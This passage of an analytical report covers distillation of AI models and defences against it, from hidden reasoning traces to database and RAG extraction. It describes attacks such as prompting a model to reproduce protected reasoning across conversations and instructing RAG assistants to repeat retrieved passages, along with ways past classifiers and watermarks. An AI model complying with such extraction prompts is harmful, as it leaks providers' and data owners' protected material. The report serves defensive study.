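| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full traces clearly helped, and they improved scores on tests of attacking software even though the teacher was doing defensive work. But the student with only summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student with full traces did before it. A company that can run its own reinforcement learning could therefore make up for some of the benefit it loses when the provider hides the full traces.

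For all these scores, each student could use about 520,000 tokens of reasoning, on a weighted count. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full traces. The latter may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the traces limits how much ability passes to a copy, and plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

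Distillers were trying to get models' reasoning before providers had such figures. In its February disclosure, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual traces. Reasoning that a model writes afterwards may differ from the reasoning it used the first time, but it can still be good training material, as can ordinary answers.

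### Encrypted reasoning and the July 2026 campaign

Even if the user sees only a summary, the model may need its full reasoning again later. A coding agent, for example, might reason, run a test on the customer's machine, and then continue from the result. The provider can store the reasoning between requests, or encrypt it and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. Only the provider's machines can decrypt it. The second option suits customers who don't want the provider to keep their data.

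The encryption keeps the customer from reading the block directly. But the model receives the decrypted text, so a user who can get the model to repeat it doesn't need the key. Secrecy then depends on the model refusing and on filters catching the leak.

In a July 2026 campaign, attackers used this weakness against OpenAI. They took protected reasoning from one conversation into another, where they got the model to reproduce it in readable form. OpenAI says they did not break its encryption, enter a database or get direct access to stored conversations.

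Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI traced the earliest activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw over 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fitted the extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users. It isn't sure that all of them belonged to one campaign.

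At the peak, each user averaged four requests in two days, too few to reach any usable rate limit or give a per-account monitor much evidence. But the requests shared a distinctive purpose, which probably made them easier to recognise than a campaign of ordinary mathematics questions.

The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. If all of them had succeeded and each trace had contained 10,000 tokens, the attackers would have collected 160 million tokens in the two days. That is 2.5% of the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1. The attackers may have been testing a method they planned to use on a larger scale, though traces from a leading model are also more useful per token than most training text.

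OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It published no technical evidence for this and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons, so outsiders can't check the claim.

OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up checks, and closed the gap that let protected reasoning move between conversations. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, after the campaign had ended. OpenAI says other companies' models have the weakness too, and it shared information through the Frontier Model Forum. A company could avoid this problem by giving customers no reasoning at all, encrypted or not, but it would then have to store the traces itself or let the model restart its reasoning after every step.

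### Anthropic's October figures

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that it uses a two-stage classifier to look for requests that try to retrieve protected reasoning, and that it has restricted the movement of traces between models, conversations and accounts. Accounts that keep making such requests get lower limits and may lose access. Anthropic says that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

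That number comes from Anthropic's own estimate of how many reasoning tokens attackers extracted on its platform, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. The estimate usefully describes real attackers rather than simulated ones, but it includes only the extraction Anthropic detects. If Anthropic used to detect 80% of extraction and now detects 40%, because the remaining attackers hide better, a measured tenfold drop would be a real drop of only fivefold. The estimate would also miss any attackers who moved to Claude through a cloud company or to another provider's models.

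Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet made a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to bypass all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that the company compares their robustness to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Skilled testers have found ways past such safeguards given enough time, and a distiller with a large budget could keep paying people to look for a way through.

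Faster bans may explain part of the drop. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start. An account running at the average pace of Alibaba's busiest day would send about 72 requests in two hours. If the account cost $5, that would add seven cents to the price of each answer, compared with less than a cent if it lasted a day. Attackers could send requests much faster, but the accounts would be easier to spot.

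According to Anthropic, the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. A company whose coding agents send 2,000 requests a day might see up to two wrong blocks a day. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. The charges apply in categories with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, including suspected distillation. If Anthropic charges the normal input price, a blocked request to Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens would cost the customer 20 cents, though the interruption to the agent's work would probably cost more. Charging makes it more expensive for attackers to keep testing the filter, but honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

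### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models attack them. Each attacker had only the information that an outside user would have, and could adapt to what the target did. The attackers tried to extract reasoning from either the current question or an earlier one. The percentages below are averages over the six attackers, and the number of attempts is calculated assuming that attempts are independent.

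| Reasoning from | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences | Attempts per success, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% | 2 and 500 |
| The current question | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4 and 111 |

The widely reported fall in success rate from 54.0% to 0.2% overstates the improvement against an attacker who wants traces for a set of problems and can extract them from either earlier or current questions. Such an attacker would previously have used earlier questions but would now use current ones, so their success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a 60-fold reduction rather than a 270-fold one.

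OpenAI changed several things between the two models. It used past successful attacks to train GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks the input for such attempts, and another checks the output for leaks, including the values that the model passes to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. Because the two columns differ in both the model and its defences, the test can't show which change had the largest effect. OpenAI has begun adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would help separate their effects.

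An average success rate can also hide one strong attacker. If the six made equal numbers of attempts, one could have succeeded 1.2% of the time against the new defences while the other five always failed. Attempts in a real campaign are not independent either, because an attacker that finds a working method can reuse it. The July campaign depended on one method that thousands of accounts could repeat, and a test run before anyone had thought of that method would have missed it.

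Even a success rate of 0.9% could yield many traces at the scale of the largest campaigns. If all of the nearly 3 million requests on Alibaba's busiest day had been attempts to obtain traces, this rate would have produced about 27,000. If each trace contained 10,000 tokens, matching DeepSeek's 6.4 billion tokens would take 24 days at that pace. But the attackers would have to send more than a hundred failed requests for each success, and those failures would help OpenAI find the accounts. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

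As 日本時事新聞 notes, OpenAI's report gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests. This makes its success rates hard to judge, because a model that refused every question about its work would have scored 0% in this test. Anthropic published a false-alarm rate and an estimate from real traffic, while OpenAI published success rates from a controlled test, so nobody can tell from these figures which company protects its reasoning better.

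### What the protections cost developers

OpenAI's fix ties each piece of protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anything earlier in the conversation changes, the service discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read newer models' reasoning.

Developers often change earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons. Long conversations are expensive to send, so their software summarizes old messages or shortens long test results. With the new models, such a change discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to regenerate that reasoning, which adds cost and delay and can lower the quality of its answers. If an agent has taken 40 steps with 2,000 tokens of reasoning each, an edit at step 10 discards about 60,000 tokens. Regenerating them would cost $1.50 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.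 OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without altering it, and to shorten long conversations with its own compression feature, which preserves later reasoning.

Since 31 August, Anthropic has prevented new API accounts from editing some earlier parts of conversations, which has forced some developers to update their software. Applying the rule to new accounts first spares established customers, but it also lets attackers with older accounts keep making these edits. Those accounts could become more valuable on the grey market.

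OpenAI also changed its usage policies on 20 November. They now explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, and forbid using its models to write, grade or select training material for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Companies must get approval before reselling direct access to the models, but don't need it to build a model into their own products. The approval requirement gives OpenAI a clear reason to close a relay's accounts, but operators who already use false names are unlikely to seek approval.

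Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. In the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, software developer O'Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when an agent works on its own for a long time. The trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, which lets a developer step in before the agent deletes something important. Xu and colleagues also consider the loss of transparency a drawback for users, because the model may be making decisions for them. They add that the protection can be broken.

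O'Shei admits that traces are not always reliable. Summaries also preserve some of the warning, and a provider can run its own checks on the full text. But the provider doesn't know what each customer's agent is supposed to do. An agent that deletes a folder of old files might be following instructions at one company and making a disastrous mistake at another, and the summary may omit the reasoning that would distinguish the two.

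A provider could show full reasoning traces only to vetted customers, much as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5. That would help large companies that run many agents and are willing to be reviewed. But it would make their logins more valuable to a distiller, and small developers would still see only the summaries.

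## Altering answers so that copies learn less

A student model can learn a good deal from a provider's answers even when the reasoning is hidden. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter answers so that customers can still use them but a student learns less. A provider can reword the answer, rewrite the reasoning that comes with it, add mistakes to some answers, or change how the model picks each word. It can also add a statistical mark that shows up later in a copy, which reveals the copying but doesn't prevent it.

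Altering answers to prevent copying is worthwhile only if it harms a model trained on them much more than it harms customers. If the copy and the answers customers receive both lose a fifth of their accuracy, the provider is no better off than if it had sold a weaker model.

### Rewording, mistakes and missing steps

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured both losses. The model Qwen3-14B answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang altered the answers in nine ways and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version. The table shows four of the nine. The last column gives the accuracy a customer would get from the altered service, calculated from the percentage losses Jiang reports.

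| Alteration | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Customer, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Strongest rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Rewording gave no measurable protection. Most of the differences between students are probably noise, since 1.6 points on the mathematics test is eight questions out of 500, and 2.4 points on the programming test is four out of 164. Rewording did lower the accuracy of the code customers received, by 9% to 12%, because the rewriting model sometimes broke working programs. Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts lowered mathematics scores by 18 points for customers and by about one point for the student, though it also lowered the student's conversation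 score from 8.2 to 7.6 out of ten.

Removing the working was the only change that clearly hurt the student, but Jiang's filter seems to have often deleted or mangled the final result too. The filter worked on finished answers, so deleting only the steps should have left the result as correct as before, yet accuracy for the customer fell to 12.6%. If the results were damaged, the student learned from broken answers, and a provider that removed only the steps might see a smaller effect.

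Jiang's attacker asked each question once and kept every answer. An attacker who could check the answers would discard the wrong ones and, at a 30% error rate, would need only about 1.4 times as many queries to collect the same number of correct answers. The teacher and student models also belong to the same family, which may make copying easier. Jiang gives no score for the student before training, so the results don't show how much it learned from the teacher.

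### Choosing words that harm the student

Antidistillation sampling alters the choice of tokens while the model generates an answer. Often several next tokens would work equally well, and the method favours the ones that would most harm the performance of a student model trained on them.

The provider can't see the attacker's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It first works out g, the direction in which changing the stand-in's parameters θ most increases its errors on a chosen task. Training on a token t pushes the parameters towards making t more likely, so t is harmful if that push points along g. To estimate this, the provider moves the parameters a small distance along g, scaled by ε, and checks how much more likely t becomes:

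Δ(t) = [ln q(t; θ + εg) − ln q(t; θ)] / ε,

where q is the stand-in's probability for t. The teacher then picks t with a probability proportional to p(t) × e^(λΔ(t)), where p is its ordinary probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would normally write "so" 60% of the time and "then" 40%. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then", it writes "then" 64% of the time.

As λ grows, the teacher more often picks tokens that make its own answers worse. Libon and colleagues report that the method lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%.

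Two other defences also aim to reduce what a copy learns from the teacher's answers. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer, while trace rewriting has a language model rewrite each complete answer, including any reasoning, before the customer sees it. Liu and colleagues tested all three defences on 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using a 7-billion-parameter student that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The table shows the student's average accuracy on six tests.

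| How the attacker trained the student | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the answers | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Imitating answers to generated follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Learning to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest loss was 3.5 points. The other changes were about one point or less, and two of the students did slightly better with altered answers. The benchmark doesn't report how much each defence harmed the teacher, so it doesn't show whether a provider could have tolerated a stronger setting.

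### What counts as breaking a defence

A defence may stop one attacker but fail against another who has more queries or a slightly different API. Libon and colleagues want any claim of protection to specify the attacker's budget for queries, the budget for distinct prompts, and which API features the attacker can use. They retested antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, looking at settings where the teacher model still got at least 70% right.

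The altered answers often contained repeated passages. At the stronger settings, students trained on them did worse than if they had never seen them. Deleting the repetition, which takes no extra queries, lifted the student above its starting score at every setting. An attacker with twice as many queries as prompts could also ask again after a wrong answer, and at the three weakest settings the student then learned almost as much as from unaltered answers. Some APIs let users supply the beginning of the model's answer, and fixing a single word this way added about five more points. Anthropic removed that feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

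An honest customer would also ask again after a wrong answer. If each attempt is right with probability a, independently of the others, the customer needs 1/a attempts on average, or about 1.4 when a is 70%. Libon and colleagues suggest allowing the attacker at least as many queries as such a customer would need, since the provider can hardly forbid that number. With these queries, the student recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at the stronger settings. The attacker must be able to recognise a right answer, which is easy for mathematics problems with known solutions but hard for legal advice.

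A distiller can also keep training the student after it has finished imitating the teacher. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier tests ignored this, although a company building a leading model would normally go on to reinforcement learning (RL). They trained two small students on answers altered by antidistillation sampling, using a low setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% and a mild one that reduced it by 30%. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, before and after RL.

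| Answers the student imitated | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered, low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered, mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

Reinforcement learning closed the gap between Qwen students trained on altered and unaltered answers. But it also removed nearly all the benefit of distillation. The student that imitated unaltered answers finished only 0.3 points ahead of one that had imitated nothing, so the defence had almost no advantage left to remove.

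The defence held up with the Llama student, which gained 3.6 points from imitating unaltered answers. Students that imitated altered answers finished with lower scores than the one that imitated nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. They also argue that a provider would be unlikely to accept even a 10% loss of accuracy, which is a stronger objection to the defence than the reinforcement learning results.

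The researchers have better evidence that copies can still learn well from the summaries that providers show in place of hidden reasoning. They used a weak model to expand the summaries into full working. After reinforcement learning, a student model trained on the expanded working did about as well on hard mathematics problems as one trained on the original reasoning. OpenAI found a lasting gap between training on summaries and training on full traces, but it tested security tasks and used a different student model.

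### Marks that reveal a copy

A mark can leave an answer as useful as before. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens together select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the provider adds 2 to the score of each token in that quarter. Where the model has no preference of its own, it then picks a favoured token about 71% of the time instead of 25%. A student trained on enough marked text may pick up a slight preference for the same tokens. The provider can test a suspected copy by counting them. If n tokens include k favoured ones, it calculates

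z = (k − 0.25n) / √(0.1875n).

A model that picks favoured tokens 27% of the time scores about 4.6 over 10,000 tokens. An unmarked model would score that high by chance in about two of every million tests.

That figure assumes that tokens are independent, but real text repeats phrases and patterns. Liu and colleagues found a case where such a test was badly misleading. For a student trained on marked answers, the test put the chance of seeing so strong a mark in an unmarked model at about one in 40 million. The result was practically the same for a student trained on unmarked answers, so the provider would have detected a mark that it never planted. When the student was trained in either of two other ways, the marked copy showed no convincing sign of a mark. Antidistillation fingerprinting, a related method, found nothing in two of the three marked copies and almost nothing in the third.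 The attackers used only 1,000 answers, and larger campaigns might pass a mark on more reliably.

Comparing models without planting a mark was no more reliable. DuFFin checks how often a suspect model gives the same answers as the original on multiple-choice questions. Three real copies matched the original 25% to 47% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which came from the same developer as the original but was not a copy, matched it 71% of the time.

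An attacker may also try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training. In the benchmark, translating them into French and back weakened one mark but lowered the student's accuracy from 58% to 49%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by only two points but weakened the mark less. The mark was too faint to prove anything even before the rewriting.

### Answers that don't fit together

The defences above treat every account alike. Two others penalise an account more as its queries range more widely, and try to stop an attacker from combining answers from many accounts.

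One protects encoders, models that turn an image into a long list of numbers. Customers use these lists to train small classifiers of their own. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, divide the possible lists into 4,096 buckets and track the fraction E that each account has reached. They add random noise with standard deviation

σ = 10⁻⁶ × (e^(13.8 × E/0.8) − 1).

In tests, datasets representing honest users filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. The noise level, σ, is about 0.0002 when 30% of the buckets are filled, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. Noise of 0.5 was enough to make the lists useless.

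An attacker could keep E low on each account by splitting queries across several, so B4B also scrambles each account's lists differently. A customer's classifier learns from scrambled lists almost as well as from the originals. An attacker with two accounts must send some of the same images through both to work out how to convert one account's lists into the other's. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of small photographs.

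| User | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Copy from one account, 50,000 queries | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Copy from one account, 100,000 queries | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Copy from two accounts, 50,000 queries each | not tested | 39.6% |
| Copy from six accounts, 16,700 queries each | not tested | 26.6% |

Dubiński and colleagues report that an attacker with ten accounts had no usable data left. But they capped the total at about 100,000 queries in the tests with several accounts. In the two-account test, each account used 10,000 queries on shared images. At that rate, ten accounts with 10,000 queries each would have none left. An attacker who could send 50,000 queries from each account would have 40,000 left per account.

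The scrambling may also be easier to undo than these results suggest. The main tests used affine transformations, which multiply each list by a fixed table of numbers and add a constant. Without noise, 2,049 suitable shared images would be enough to determine the conversion exactly for lists of 2,048 numbers, and an attacker who kept each account to a narrow subject would receive little noise. Reducing the lists to zeros and ones instead was harder to reverse but lowered honest customers' scores by 1.6 points.

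Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, adapt the approach to graph networks, which analyse linked records such as research papers with authors in common. They divide the training data into communities of closely linked records and track the fraction τ that each account's queries have reached. If the service returns a class for each record, it swaps the predicted class with a randomly chosen one with probability

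ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(10(1−2τ))).

The level of alteration rises from 0.03% when an account has reached a tenth of the communities to 50% at half and 98% at seven-tenths. On a collection of 3,025 papers in three classes, the defence cut one copy's accuracy from 88.5% to 36.9%, little better than guessing. A customer interested in a single community still got 88.7% accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also let the attacker repeat each query and average the answers. This barely helped with fewer than 200 repeats. In a test where the service returned lists of numbers, a copy made with 2,000 repeats was still about 14 points less accurate than one made without the defence. A provider could block this attack by adding the same noise each time it answers the same query.

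For services that return such lists, ADAGE also scrambles each account's answers differently. In a test with 2 to 20 accounts, copying reportedly took about 162 to 1,107 times as much computation as training a model from scratch. But training a model on graphs of this size takes little computation. A leading language model costs so much to train that an attacker could spend heavily on converting answers and still save money.

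Text poses a more basic problem, because a provider can't scramble a paragraph without making it unreadable. Every account receives readable text, so an attacker can pool paragraphs from two accounts without converting anything. Giving each account its own wording probably wouldn't help, since Jiang's student models learned about as much from reworded answers as from the originals.

ADAGE has the same difficulty when it returns only classes, which it doesn't scramble. If a graph has 50 communities and ten accounts each query only five of them, every account has a τ of 10% and ADAGE returns more than 99.9% of the classes unaltered. Xu and colleagues suggest making revealing queries more expensive in this case.

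Wide coverage is also weak evidence that a user is copying a language model. A company that runs a general chatbot on the API sends questions on a wide range of topics, so a penalty based on coverage would soon degrade the answers it receives. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that honest users with very varied queries may face stronger penalties, but expect such users to be rare for graph networks.

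### Degrading answers in secret

A provider could spare most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects, as the US agencies advise. An attacker who is blocked knows to switch accounts, but one who receives subtly worse answers may add them to the training data before noticing. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as evidence that providers already do something similar. The leak showed that Anthropic's API silently inserted made-up tool descriptions into some sessions.

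Detectors will often flag the wrong customers. In a population of 100,000 accounts with 50 colluders, like the one Khilar considered, a detector that caught every colluder but had a false positive rate of one in a thousand would also flag about 100 honest customers. If each sent 1,000 questions a day, and altered answers were wrong ten percentage points more often, those customers would receive about 10,000 extra wrong answers a day. They wouldn't know that their answers had been altered, as with Fable 5's original hidden safeguard.

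Altered answers can also reach people who have no account with the provider. When Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, any mistakes Anthropic had planted in the answers would have reached programmers who thought they were using Kimi.

A capable distiller can spot bad answers more easily than most customers can. It can run the code, check results against known solutions or ask another provider's model. The agencies say the accused companies already look for deliberately worsened answers. A small firm that asks a question because it doesn't know the answer may have no way to check the one it gets.

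The harm to a wrongly suspected customer depends on the alteration. A mark that leaves the answer intact does no harm, and a shorter explanation may only be inconvenient. A false statement about a drug dose, or a hidden fault in a program, could injure someone. A provider can instead tell the customer that it is reducing the service, much as Anthropic does when it passes a blocked Fable 5 request to a weaker model. This warns an attacker, but it also lets an honest customer appeal. In tests so far, altering answers has given too little protection to justify planting false ones, except perhaps where the evidence against an account is very strong and no one else depends on the answers it receives.

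## Databases, knowledge bases and crawled websites

A competitor who collects a database's answers gets part of the product itself, whereas a model's answers can only help them imitate the model. Data owners use the same kinds of caps, filters and altered answers as AI companies, and by the 1970s computer scientists were studying how these protections fail.

### How two permitted totals reveal a salary

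A statistical database answers questions about groups of people while keeping each person's record secret. A simple protection is to refuse questions about groups of fewer than k people. If a college has only one female professor of computer science, for example, the total salary of its female computer science professors is her salary. The service also has to refuse questions about groups of more than n − k people, where n is the number of people in the database. Otherwise a user could find the professor's salary by subtracting the total for everyone except her from the total for everyone.

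*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this rule almost never works. Its example is an invented college with 12 people and k = 2, so the service answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10 people. A user who knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor asks two permitted questions.

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
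| Difference (Dodd) | 1 | $15,000 |

A tracker is a group, such as the four women in the second row, that lets a user work out an answer the service would refuse to give. This one works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone. Any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can serve as a general tracker, such as the college's seven men. The user first adds the men's total of $104,000 to the women's $90,000 to get $194,000 for the whole college. The user then asks for the total for everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and for everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). Together, these two totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting $194,000 from their sum of $209,000 leaves Dodd's $15,000.

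Raising k doesn't solve the problem until the database is nearly useless. General trackers exist only if k is at most a quarter of n, but a method that uses two overlapping groups works when k is as much as a third of n. With k = 4, the college's service would answer only questions about four to eight people, and Denning and colleagues could still work out that Dodd had given $50 to political campaigns. To rule out both methods in a database of 12,000 people, the provider would have to refuse every question about 4,000 people or fewer. Even then, a tracker for one particular person might work.

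A rate limit hardly matters when an attack takes two to six queries. Finding a tracker may take a little longer. In one medical database, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten characteristics of a patient could find a tracker, if one existed, within 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries.

The service would have to record what it had already revealed, and *Secure Databases* (1979) pointed out that the access controls of the time kept no such history. Keeping a separate history for each account would not be enough, because one account could request the $90,000 total and another the $75,000 total.

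Denning later proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the group, so that users could no longer choose exactly which records went into it. Sampling errors matter little in an average over thousands of people, but they can easily hide one person's salary. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, by Denning and Schlorer, explains that adding random noise to the data has a similar effect.

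### Too many answers that are too accurate

The noise a service needs depends on how many questions it answers. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Dinur and Nissim considered a database in which each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1. A user may choose any set of people and ask how many have a 1, and the service returns the count with a small error. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, a user can reconstruct nearly the whole database with a number of questions that grows only slightly faster than n.

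Suppose a database covers 10,000 people, and an attacker's guess at its contents is wrong about 1,000 of them. For a random half of the population, the guessed count and the true count typically differ by about √1,000/2, or 16. If the service's errors never exceed 3, a few questions are enough to rule out this guess. With enough questions, the attacker can rule out every guess that is wrong about that many people. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds a guess that fits the answers without trying every possible guess. Each question concerns about 5,000 people, so a rule against questions about small groups would not block any of them.

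### Differential privacy as a query budget

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much all of a service's answers together can reveal about one person. Suppose two databases are identical except that one includes your record. A service is ε-differentially private if no set of answers is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. If an observer starts out 50% sure that your record is included, the answers can raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1, or 52% when ε is 0.1.

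The privacy losses add up, so ten answers with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. The provider can therefore set a query budget. It decides how much total loss it will accept, subtracts each answer's ε from that amount, and stops answering when nothing is left. Unlike a rate limit, this budget doesn't reset after a set period.

The provider can use the privacy budget for a few accurate answers or many rough ones. A common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to each count, where ε is the amount of budget used for that count. With a total budget of 1, the service could answer one question with a typical error of about 1.4 people, or 100 questions with a typical error of about 141 people each. More careful accounting can make the budget last longer, but it still runs out.

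This noise also defeats trackers. Suppose the college had 12,000 people, nobody earned more than $25,000, and the service used ε = 0.5 for each salary total. The noise in each total would have a standard deviation of about $71,000, which is less than 0.1% of a women's total of $90 million. But if the user subtracted one total from another, the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of about $100,000, far too much for the user to work out a salary of $15,000.

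The guarantee weakens if users share their answers. Ten users with a budget of 1 each can together cause a loss of 10, enough in principle to turn even odds into near certainty. A provider can give all users one shared budget, which preserves the protection but gives each user fewer or less accurate answers, or it can give them separate budgets and accept weaker protection if they collude. The provider can't avoid this choice by trusting its customers not to collude, because one party can pose as ten users.

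*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate budgets can fail even if nobody colludes. One reason is that answers given to one user can influence the data that another user later asks about. For instance, an advertiser may show more adverts because of what it has measured, and those adverts become part of the data a rival measures. Adding a shared budget to the separate ones creates another leak. If many users ask a follow-up question only when their first result is high, the shared budget runs out sooner when the true value is high. A newcomer whose query the service refuses therefore learns something about the data without using any of its own budget.

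### Protecting a shared budget from fake domains

Tholoniat and colleagues studied a draft web standard called Attribution, which lets advertisers measure whether their adverts lead to purchases without tracking people across sites. The browser records which adverts a user has seen. When the user buys something, the browser sends an encrypted report to a service that combines many reports and adds noise. The browser also keeps the privacy budgets and sends an empty report once the relevant budget runs out.

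A shared budget lets an attacker deprive everyone else of data. In the tests, each browser had a shared budget of 8 a day, and any one advertiser could use only 1. A malicious site could register adverts for eight domains it owned and send a visitor's browser through each one, and each domain would then request a measurement. One visit would use up the budget, and honest advertisers would receive nothing useful from that browser for the rest of the day.

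Limiting the number of requests would be a poor defence, because most legitimate requests use none of the budget. A browser uses budget only when a user who saw a relevant advert on one site later does something on another. Big Bird, the researchers' system, therefore sets quotas on how much of the shared budget can go to adverts shown on any one site, and how much to purchases on any one site. A single user action, such as a click, can bring in only two or three new domains.

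The researchers tested Big Bird on real advertising data covering 1.4 million devices. They gave a simulated attacker 25 domains and the traffic of the ten busiest sites. The table shows the median error in honest advertisers' measurements.

| Shared budget | No attack | Attacker choosing domains at random | Attacker who knows every remaining quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without quotas | 5.2% | 48.5% | about 48% |
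| With Big Bird | 5.2% | 5.5% | 28.6% |

A real attacker would probably fall between the two simulated ones, since it would be hard to know how much quota remained in every browser. Even the simulated attacker that knew this gained very little from having more domains. The error was about 29% with 10 domains and no higher with 100, but it fell to 11% when the attacker had the traffic of sites ranked 41st to 50th instead of the ten busiest. Big Bird therefore forces the attacker to attract real visitors, which costs far more than registering domains.

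The quotas need careful tuning. When the researchers cut the quota for each advertising site from 2 to 0.5, the error rose to 14% without any attack. When they raised it to 5, even the random attacker pushed the error to about 20%. The shared budget of 8 also permits substantial leakage in the worst case. An observer could go from even odds to 99.97% certainty about whether a browser's data for that day were included, though the actual leakage may be much smaller.

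The draft standard has adopted Big Bird's method. A company that sells access to an ordinary database couldn't copy it directly, because its customers don't produce a comparable record of visits and purchases. It would have to base the quotas on something else that is hard to fake, such as a verified business identity.

### Assistants that answer from private documents

Differential privacy works best for totals and averages. Someone who asks a support assistant how to repair a particular machine wants the contents of one manual, and the noise that differential privacy adds would make the answer useless.

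Many such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system finds the k passages in a document store that best match the question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The documents can be worth far more than the software. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites costs of $5.1 million to $120 million for building three large knowledge bases.

The crudest way to copy a knowledge base is to tell the model to repeat the passages it has just received. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks with 200 queries each, scoring an attack at 100% if every query leaked k new passages. On a collection of company emails, the best attack scored 88% against Gemini 3 Flash, 83% against GPT-5.1 and 7% against DeepSeek-V3. *LeakDojo* also found that models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, so upgrading an assistant's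 model may make its documents easier to steal.

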